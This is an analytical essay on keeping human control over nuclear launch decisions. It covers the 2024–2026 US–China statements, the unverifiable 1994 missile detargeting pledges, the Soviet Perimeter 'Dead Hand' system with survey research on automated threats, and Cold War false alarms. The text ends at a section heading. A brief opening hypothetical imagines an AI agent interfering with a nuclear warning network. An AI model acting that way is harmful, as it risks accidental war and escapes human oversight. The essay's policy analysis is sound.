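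The channel is a confidence-building measure. If an AI agent interfered with a warning network, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before the other side concluded that it was under attack. American and Chinese experts had raised this danger that month in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Neither government would learn from the channel how the other makes a launch decision. On 19 November, nearly two months after the visit, Veja reported that its details were not yet settled.

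### What was on the table before Shenzhen

In November 2026 Xi was due to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. A week beforehand the South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in nuclear command, aiming for an agreement to control its use. Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani newspaper, quoted one of the Post's sources as saying that negotiators were concentrating on areas where consensus was possible, particularly AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The source added that Beijing saw progress on nuclear matters as a way to steady its overall relations with Washington.

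The negotiators had dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the list of subjects, according to *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), a summary of the same report in the Russian business daily Kommersant. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. AI in nuclear command may have been attractive partly because it was one of the few nuclear subjects the countries could discuss without talking about the size of their arsenals.

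Before the 2023 Woodside summit, the Post had also predicted a nuclear AI agreement, but none appeared. Its 2026 report was more cautious. Its sources described a possible outcome, and half of it came about.

### Three accounts of 19 November 2026

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint statement, which China's state news agency, Xinhua, published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reforming the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. AI does not appear in any of them. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first issued together in 1985. They also said their countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but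 gave no date. AI in command systems could come up in those talks, but the leaders did not commit to discussing it.

Trump and Xi had met separately earlier that day, and the accounts of that meeting differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended, gave the American version on CNBC on 20 November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement on military AI one of the trip's main achievements. He described it in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that super intelligence makes, super intelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

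These are three different rules. The first applies to every military decision that involves AI, down to a drone choosing a target. The other two apply only to "major" actions or operations, and Bessent did not define "major". A swarm of autonomous drones sinking one ship might break the first rule but not the third. A nuclear strike would be a major operation on any sensible reading, so the understanding presumably covers it, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters reported.

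Bessent's account therefore covers a much broader range of weapons than the Lima sentence, but it is looser about what the human has to do. He spoke of human involvement, while Biden and Xi had affirmed human control. He also referred to decisions that super intelligence "makes", which suggests that he imagined a machine deciding with a person somewhere in the process. He may have been speaking loosely on television, but his remarks are the most detailed account of the understanding that anyone in either government has given.

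The Chinese account does not contain this agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries "should" strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and Xinhua did not mention the armed forces. Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but attributed the remarks on AI only to Xi.

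The two versions are compatible. Bessent may have been reporting Trump's answer to the proposal that Xinhua recorded, or an exchange that Beijing chose to leave out. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. But if an American official accused China of breaking the understanding, Chinese diplomats could point to their own published record, which contains no promise about military operations.

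On 20 November, the White House also published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). It is one government's summary, so it cannot supply the shared wording that the two accounts lack.

Since then the two governments have said little to close the gap. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for super intelligence, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". China's foreign ministry confirmed the action plan without giving details or a timeline (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). On 28 November Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed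 out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

| Text | Form | What it covers | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Matching sentences in two readouts | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Statement of national policy | When China would use nuclear weapons | None |
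| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate announcements | Talks, and urgent contact about AI incidents | Sets no limit to check |
| Trump–Xi, as told by Bessent, November 2026 | Television interview | Human involvement in military decisions, or in "major" operations | None described |
| Trump–Xi, as told by Xinhua, November 2026 | Chinese readout | Xi's call to keep AI in general under human control | None |
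| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | Joint declaration | Nuclear war, and a dialogue on nuclear risks | None |

### A first step, or a promise that binds no one

Sullivan's case for the Lima sentence was that agreement on a simple principle makes the next agreement easier. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a broader version of this argument in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The centre considers a return to the treaties of the superpower era unlikely now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. But concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms control formats. The centre thinks AI in the nuclear domain might offer more room for agreement than other AI issues or other nuclear issues.

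The events of 2024 give this some support. Beijing was refusing formal arms control talks and had declined the South Korean blueprint, yet it accepted a sentence about human control. After the change of American president, Trump's officials had strong political reasons to drop something Biden had negotiated, but they returned from Shenzhen with a related understanding and presented it as their own success.

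Sceptics can cite Putin himself. According to The Korea Times, he acknowledged after the three-power summit that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line about nuclear war but said that "we need much more than rhetoric". The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen argued that the year's summits had served Beijing's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

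A more basic objection to the Lima sentence is that it required no concession from either side, since by Sullivan's own account nobody was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. A government that intended to keep a human in charge and one quietly planning an automatic system could both have affirmed it. Beijing's agreement was therefore weak evidence about how China's command system works or will work. Sullivan could fairly answer that he had never claimed otherwise, and that he wanted to find out whether the two governments could agree on anything in this area.

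As a second step after Lima, the understanding that Bessent described two years later should have been more specific. It covers more weapons, but in vaguer language, and it still omits the stages that the Lima sentence left out. China has continued to reject three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. Trump has told APEC leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. He could still accept a bilateral arrangement, but since he objects to outsiders controlling AI companies, he seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine American military software.

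The most promising openings are probably the two sets of talks the leaders have agreed to in principle, one between Washington and Beijing on AI and one among all three capitals on nuclear risks. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Working-level officials could start by writing a single version of what Trump and Xi agreed and publishing it in English and Chinese, a modest task that needs no inspectors.

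## The 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles at each other

Three decades before the statements on human control, the nuclear powers exchanged a promise that none of them could check. On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic missiles, the long-range weapons that can reach the other country's homeland. According to the text in Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), the official collection of American presidential documents, the missiles would "not be targeted" by 30 May.

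The idea seems to have been Russian. In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, said it came from a small office in the ministry after the failed coup of August 1991. Yeltsin raised it with the UN secretary-general in January 1992 and with Clinton in Vancouver the following year.

Britain joined a month after the Moscow announcement, when it issued a joint declaration with Russia on 15 February. Prime Minister John Major later told Parliament that he and Yeltsin had signed an agreement on detargeting, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of its debates.

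China made its first such arrangement with Russia. On 3 September 1994, the two countries' presidents promised not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other or use nuclear weapons first against each other. The countries reaffirmed both promises in a 1996 joint statement circulated by the United Nations. They then put them into Article 2 of their 2001 friendship treaty, the only treaty to contain a version of the pledge. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 14 August 2001* (2001) reproduces the treaty.

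The United States and China took longer to agree, because China wanted the United States to adopt a no-first-use policy in return. China dropped that condition in 1998, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. On 27 June, Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that neither country would target the strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control" at the other. The White House fact sheet containing this pledge, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), gives no deadline or technical detail.

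### What changed inside the missiles

A long-range missile's computers can store several targets. On the day of the Moscow announcement, the White House (1994) explained that until then American missiles on alert had routinely been set to a target from the war plan. Under the new arrangement, the submarine-launched Trident I and Trident II and the land-based Peacekeeper would hold no targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so the Air Force would set it to areas of ocean. The change applied "day-to-day" and did not affect American commitments to NATO's contingency plans.

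The White House said only that Moscow had described the measures for its own missiles as "comparable". Other accounts conflicted. Kozin wrote that Russia would withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles by the deadline. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional subcommittee that it had not. According to his *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer suggested in *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, that Russian missiles normally received their targets along with the launch signal, so Russia probably had very little to remove.

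These differences matter most in an accident. If Kozin or Felgenhauer was right, a Russian missile launched by mistake would probably have had no target. If Blair was right, it would have switched automatically to its main wartime target, which might have been Chicago or a missile silo in Montana.

Staff could quickly re-aim the missiles, whatever their setting. Blair testified that the Russian General Staff could re-aim all its silo missiles at the United States in ten seconds, with a single order over a computer network called Signal-A. That was about one per cent of the 15 minutes he estimated Russia's procedures allowed for responding to an attack. Russian commanders gave longer times. General Igor Sergeyev, who ran the country's land-based missile forces, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that most of its missiles could be retargeted in minutes. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting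 and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) reports that Rear Admiral Viktor Patrushev said submarines at sea would need an hour.

Blair believed the United States could re-aim its missiles as fast as Russia could, while Felgenhauer thought the Minuteman force would take a while. Defenders of the agreement did not claim it would slow an attack. Kozin conceded that officers could reload the computers within minutes of receiving an order.

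### Why nobody could look

A satellite image of a silo can't show whether the missile inside is aimed at Chicago, at the sea or at nothing, and an inspector standing beside the missile couldn't tell either. The inspector would have to read the missile's computer or the network that feeds it, and these may hold wartime targets, which a nuclear state has every reason to hide. Even then, the reading might be out of date ten seconds later. New START's inspectors could count warheads because warheads, unlike target settings, stay the same long enough to be checked.

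The two governments did not try to solve this problem. Felgenhauer noted that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the change, and Blair said the agreement had no provision for verification. When *60 Minutes* asked Sergeyev whether either side could check, he said they had no systems for doing so and were relying on "total confidence" in each other.

In June 1997, Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, proposed requiring President Clinton to certify whether the United States could verify by technical means that a Russian missile was not aimed at it. In the House debate, recorded in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon said a Pentagon report had already concluded that the United States could not. His Democratic opponent, Ron Dellums, objected to the proposal's wording but agreed on the substance. "I think we are talking about trying to verify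 some things we cannot verify," he said.

Kozin was more optimistic. He described a proposal to attach tamper-proof electronic tags to each missile's computer so that the other country could read them by satellite. He thought this would work for missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, but hardly for those on submerged submarines.

Tags would have had two problems even on land. First, if Felgenhauer was right that Russian missiles received their targets with the launch signal, a tag could have correctly shown an empty memory until moments before launch. Second, a tag that did detect the change would have warned Washington that Moscow might be about to fire. Neither military would have wanted to give its enemy that warning, although that information would have made the pledge worth checking.

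### What the promise was worth

The best evidence of a practical benefit concerns American missiles. Blair called the agreement "entirely cosmetic and symbolic", but he also said a US missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean instead of on its Cold War target. That would have been a real gain for Russians. Whether Americans gained as much depends on which account of the Russian missiles was correct.

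Blair thought crews could easily restore the wartime targets, so detargeting offered little protection against a crew that fired without permission. It offered none against a deliberate launch based on a false warning. On 25 January 1995, three days after CBS broadcast Sergeyev's interview, the Russian military mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American attack. The alarm led to an emergency conference involving Yeltsin and activated the briefcases from which Russian leaders can authorise nuclear use. If Yeltsin had decided to fire, the missiles could have been re-aimed as part of the launch process.

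Clinton and his advisers claimed more than this. In October 1996 his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that Russian detargeting had "eliminated the risk to us of an accidental launch". Clinton said in 1998 that the agreement with China would "completely eliminate" the prospect of one. But changing a missile's target cannot prevent an accidental launch, and at most changes where the missile lands.

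The political case for detargeting is stronger. The White House spokesman Mike McCurry called it "a confidence-building measure", according to the Minnesota Daily, and that seems right. Kozin expected it to reduce the constant psychological pressure on both countries. At the Beijing summit, Clinton said that nothing better showed the value of a stable and responsible China than the new agreement, according to Public Papers of the Presidents (1998). China had earlier refused to detarget and had tried to trade the gesture for a change in American nuclear policy, which suggests that Beijing thought it was worth something.

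But the promise, like the Lima sentence, was weak evidence of intentions because a government could make it without changing anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* distinguished a symbolic "detargeting" agreement from a "nontargeting" agreement that would constrain planning. It noted that Russia and the United States still maintained detailed plans for striking each other, with close to 2,000 warheads on alert. When asked how the declaration with Russia would affect Britain's planned deployment of warheads, a British minister told Parliament that it would not (Hansard, 1994).

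The promise also caused political problems at home. By early 1997 Clinton had told audiences at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened the United States, according to a list that Weldon put into the record. Sometimes he said that no nuclear missiles of any kind were pointed at American children, although China had not yet made the United States any such promise. Weldon and Waller both complained that such claims weakened support for missile defence, so they had their own reasons for attacking them, but their objection was sound. Clinton described Russia's missiles with the same certainty as his own, although he had only Moscow's word for how they were set.

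I think the agreement was still worth making, mainly because aiming American missiles at the ocean reduced the harm an accidental launch could do. The agreement did almost nothing to make a deliberate attack harder.

### Compliance, and the pledge since

The governments reported compliance, but each could vouch only for itself. Clinton and Yeltsin's *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) mentioned "important steps" to detarget missiles, four months after their deadline. A British defence minister told Parliament in January 1996 that "all United Kingdom nuclear missiles are detargeted" (Hansard, 1996). China and Russia said again that year that they were observing their own pledge.

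No government appears to have publicly accused another of a breach. This is weak evidence of compliance, because only a spy or an intercepted message could have revealed a violation, and a government with such a source would have been reluctant to expose it. The harshest public accusations came from American critics, who said their president had exaggerated.

In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin tried to extend the pledge to all of NATO. He announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at the alliance's members, but his aides hurriedly explained that he meant only the targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. The 1994 and 1998 announcements set no end date and created no body to review them. The Chinese-Russian treaty runs for 20 years and then renews automatically every five years unless one country gives a year's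 notice.

Military practice changed much less than the announcements implied. In a later book chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair estimated that Russia and the United States still kept about a third of their strategic arsenals ready to launch within minutes.

### How far the comparison with human control goes

Human control is like a missile's target setting in the ways that made the 1994 promise impossible to verify. Both depend on how a military configures equipment that foreigners may not open, and commanders can change either without anyone abroad noticing. A warning centre could change a permission to let software send its assessments straight to the president, much as Signal-A could replace a zero flight plan.

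The similarity to detargeting is weaker at the launch end of the system. Restoring a target takes seconds, but a military that wanted to remove its launch crews would have to build new links, replace the key switches, test the result and reassign hundreds of officers. That could take years and would leave traces in budgets, contracts and people's memories. Foreign intelligence services would have a long process to watch, unlike with detargeting.

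A state that has already built such links would need less time. Blair testified that the Russian General Staff could launch silo missiles by remote command from war rooms around Moscow, bypassing the crews. People still gave that command, but replacing them with software would take much less work than rebuilding the whole system.

The two promises also apply at different times. Detargeting was a peacetime rule, so it could limit the harm from an accidental launch even though everyone expected leaders to abandon it in a war. The promise of human control has to hold during a crisis.

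Still, the ocean settings suggest why a state might keep a promise that nobody can check. They protected the United States from starting a war by accident, whatever Russia did with its own missiles. A government has a similar interest in preventing faulty software from starting a war. That interest competes with the fear that an enemy's first strike might kill the leaders who are supposed to decide.

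## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known abroad as "Dead Hand", so that its missiles would still fire if an American attack killed everyone entitled to order a launch.

Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials around the end of the Cold War. Nearly all said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. In the 1960s, Soviet military leaders thought a surprise attack would leave them almost unable to retaliate, so they wanted the means to strike first if they saw an attack coming. Political leaders later insisted on making retaliation possible instead, by hardening missile silos and improving warning and command. One of the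 improvements was a rocket that could broadcast launch orders.

In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, the American journalist who told the system's history in *The Dead Hand*, traced Perimeter to the late 1970s. By then the Soviet Union had deployed its SS-20 missiles, and a crisis over nuclear missiles in Europe was building. In the 1980s, the Soviets also worried about accurate missiles on American submarines, which could reach Soviet command posts with less warning than missiles fired from the United States.

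### How Perimeter worked

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped develop Perimeter, told *Wired* magazine that the system lay mostly dormant in peacetime and that a high official had to switch it on in a crisis. Once on, he said, it monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil.

If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the war room of the General Staff, the military high command. If it could, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, since surviving officials could order retaliation themselves. If it could not, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

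According to Hoffman, three duty officers in that globe-shaped bunker had to decide whether to fire. If they did, they would launch small command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. Bruce Blair, the specialist who testified on detargeting, gave The New York Times a similar account in 1993. He said the rockets could also send orders to bombers and, through radio relays, to submarines, and that many missiles in silos and on mobile launchers would then fire without any action by their crews.

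Getting a signal out of a deep bunker was difficult. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, trying to send a radio signal through the mountain from a command post still under construction. He proved it could be done, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Whether any version worked without people

The former officials disagreed about whether the Soviet military had an automatic launch system. General Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run the land-based missiles, said in 1992 that a system existed to launch all the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. He said commanders would switch it on only in a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the military had explored automatic systems, considered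 them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them.

Vitaly Katayev, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the defence industry, said in 1993 that Dead Hand had been "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic, because people had to activate it. Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic version and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. This conflicts with Korobushin's own account, which described the automatic system as deployed.

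Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) acknowledged in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, the contractor's study, that some of this confusion comes from how the interviewers worked. Many of the officials were uncomfortable with tape recorders, so some records rest on notes or the interviewer's memory. The interviewers tried to question people away from their colleagues but did not always manage it.

The witnesses may also have meant different things by "automatic". In Yarynich's version, sensors detected the attack, software tested the communications, and the missiles fired without their crews. An official could reasonably call that automatic, even though three officers had to act before the missiles fired. Blair described an automated system in 1993, but by 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic". Hoffman said the Soviets drew up a blueprint for a machine that would launch with no human action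 and decided it was "absolutely crazy".

Most likely, then, a version with officers in the bunker entered service and a fully automatic one did not. But the sources for this are not all independent. Hoffman relied partly on thousands of pages of documents that Katayev had collected, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The three officers' instructions, and whether they were free to refuse them, are not described in any of these accounts.

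Less is known about the system's current state. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was operational. In 2018 the Russian news agency Interfax reported that it had been modernised, in a story translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. The story covered an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general, who warned that the system might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. President Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020). In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online post, and Donald Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new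 positions.

These statements suggest that Russia still has the system, but they do not show whether officers still make the final decision or whether newer software has taken over any part of their work.

### What outsiders could detect

Perimeter is a useful test of whether other countries would notice an automatic launch system. The Soviet military flew the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and the system reportedly entered service in January 1985. Blair's description appeared in newspapers in 1993, at least eight years after the system entered service and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

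American intelligence may have known more in secret, but the Pentagon paid for the interviews and its contractor still could not establish whether an automatic trigger had ever become operational. The study did not become public until 2009.

The flights would have revealed little, because the command rocket was a modified version of an existing intercontinental missile and sat in a silo like one. An analyst who noticed its unusual radio signals might have guessed that it relayed orders, but nothing visible from space would have shown whether a person or a machine gave them.

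Accurate satellite pictures could even encourage mistakes about intentions. Soviet analysts saw that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and their high command concluded that the missiles inside were for striking first, although the pictures could not prove what American leaders planned.

Listening to communications provided more information. General Gelii Batenin told Hines that the Soviet military monitored an hourly test signal on the Western network for releasing nuclear weapons and believed it would recognise a real order. But recognising an order would not show whether a person had decided to send it.

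Public knowledge of Perimeter's inner workings comes mainly from people who had worked in the Soviet system and from the papers they kept. They talked because the Cold War was ending or over, and even then they contradicted one another. If a government secretly broke a promise never to build such a system, its own engineers and officers would therefore be more likely to expose it than foreign satellites, but their evidence might arrive years too late.

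The harder problem for a pledge, as with the Altius drone, is that a forbidden system and a permitted one can share the same hardware. If three officers were removed from the bunker, Perimeter's launch decision would become automatic, but the sensors, antennas, rockets and test flights could all stay the same. States could ban the command rockets, which are at least visible, but a living leader could also need them if ordinary communications failed. The United States had its own Emergency Rocket Communications System for transmitting orders.

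Russia has not joined the 2022 pledge or the Lima sentence. If officers are in the bunker, Perimeter would fit the Lima sentence more easily than the 2022 pledge. The pledge also covers the work that Perimeter gives to sensors and the work it takes away from silo crews.

### The argument for letting a machine retaliate

The military argument for automatic retaliation is that it removes an incentive for a surprise attack on the capital. An enemy might think such an attack worthwhile if killing a few leaders would prevent retaliation. Yarynich argued that the system could also make leaders more cautious. A leader who receives an uncertain warning might fire at once, fearing that he will soon be dead and his missiles useless. With Perimeter, he could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

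Some American writers want a similar system. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones give leaders too little time to respond. They suggested the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

A second argument is that automatic retaliation makes a threat more believable. If two countries can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational, and the other side knows it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because he can no longer swerve. A leader might do the same by handing the launch decision to a computer, which would not be deterred by the consequences.

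In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive, but they think a government could use the same technology to keep territory it had seized. They warn that Russia, for example, could invade a NATO member and threaten automatic nuclear use if the alliance intervened.

The evidence in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) comes from survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. This first warning did not mention nuclear use, but participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so.

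In one version of the explicit threat, Putin had given the order but people still controlled the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second, the automatic system was switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

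The first experiment had 800 members of the public, and the second, a few months later, had about 1,060. The researchers wanted the second to be a harder test, so they dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
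|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to raise military spending, so a government that makes them may later face a better-armed opponent.

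The 2026 article reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The results for MPs in the 2025 version of the study support only the second claim. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine controlled the launch, but they were more willing to back down when one did. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and that they might find it easier to justify backing down from an unprecedented threat.

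The MPs' results matter more than the public's because politicians are closer to the decision, but 117 people's answers about an imaginary war are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one. Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, which Perimeter's history suggests a real government would find very hard to establish. A leader could lie about having automated his weapons or about having kept humans in control. The researchers acknowledge that uncertainty about whether a system is on could weaken the threat.

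Secrecy also limits what we can learn about deterrence from Perimeter. The system could hardly have made Soviet threats more believable to Americans who had never heard of it, but it could still have reassured Soviet leaders that they did not need to fire first.

### Replies to the argument

The most obvious objection is that the system might respond to an attack that has not happened. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, had some protection against this because it required signs of explosions and a break in communications. A mistaken report of incoming missiles, like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, would not have been enough. But the research organisation RAND included a false indication of attack from Dead Hand among three main routes to an unintended nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

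The automated threat in the British experiments would be much more dangerous. A computer would fire on early-warning data alone, before any nuclear explosion, and a conventional missile or aircraft would be enough to trigger it. Its designers would also have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their fears of the United States, and its results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

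A leader who gives up the decision also loses the chance to change his mind. He might learn that a NATO pilot had crossed the line by mistake, or receive an acceptable peace offer, and be unable to stop the launch. Designers could include an override, but the threat would be less convincing because the leader could still back down. The weaker result in the second public experiment is consistent with this, although the wording changed only slightly and the sample was different.

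Enemies might also interfere with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who discovered a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network chose to exploit it. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. Tampering with an automatic system would have worse consequences, because there might be nobody left to notice that something was wrong.

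The best alternative to automatic retaliation is to make sure that some weapons and people survive an attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in various circumstances. An officer with that authority might fire without good reason, but he can also recognise an obvious mistake.

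If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, Perimeter relied on delegation to officers in a bunker. That weakens the case for automation, because Yarynich's argument about waiting does not require a fully automatic launch. A leader can wait if he trusts the officers to retaliate after his death. Only the argument from the game of chicken requires removing the officers, and unlike the argument about waiting, it would also help an aggressor.

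Some countries find it harder than others to protect their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union's geography made it hard to deploy submarines, and large land-based missiles were cheaper, so it depended heavily on silos that an enemy could target. Danilevich said that better early warning and faster launches had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, but relying on them increases the danger of firing on a false warning. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

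After he retired, Yarynich campaigned for both countries to take their missiles off high alert. According to People for Nuclear Disarmament NSW, an Australian campaign group, he worked on a study in *Foreign Affairs* that simulated 100 nuclear wars. The study rejected the claim that lower readiness would cause a dangerous race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis. Lower readiness would give leaders more time without handing any decision to a machine, provided each government could verify that the other had also lowered its readiness.

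## When human approval is only a formality

A state could hand the launch decision to a machine by removing the officers from Perimeter's bunker, or it could keep them there with nothing real to decide. Suppose software reads the sensors, reports an attack with high confidence and ranks the possible responses. A president with six minutes left approves the top one. A person made the decision, so the state has kept the Lima sentence. It could claim to have kept the 2022 pledge too, despite the "informing" clause, because an officer approved each message on the way. These approvals are meaningful only if the people giving them could have discovered that the software was wrong. Warning officers had to make that kind of discovery several times during the Cold War.

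### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet missile attack leaked into the live missile warning system during a test. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive attack. Officers opened an emergency conference. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, duty staff took about six minutes to contact the satellite and radar sites directly and learn that none had detected a launch.

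The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none, and soon afterwards a wave of land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed something different. When the command's staff telephoned NORAD, officers there had no sign of an attack. The alarm was over within minutes, though bomber crews had already started their engines. Three days later it happened again. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

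The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Soviet radars could not confirm the launches, because they would not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon many minutes later. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and did not fully trust such a new system, but that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

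Unlike the Americans, Petrov could not call somebody who had separate evidence, so he relied on his own idea of what an attack would look like. A less sceptical officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, and there would still have been a human in the loop.

### What a second screen adds

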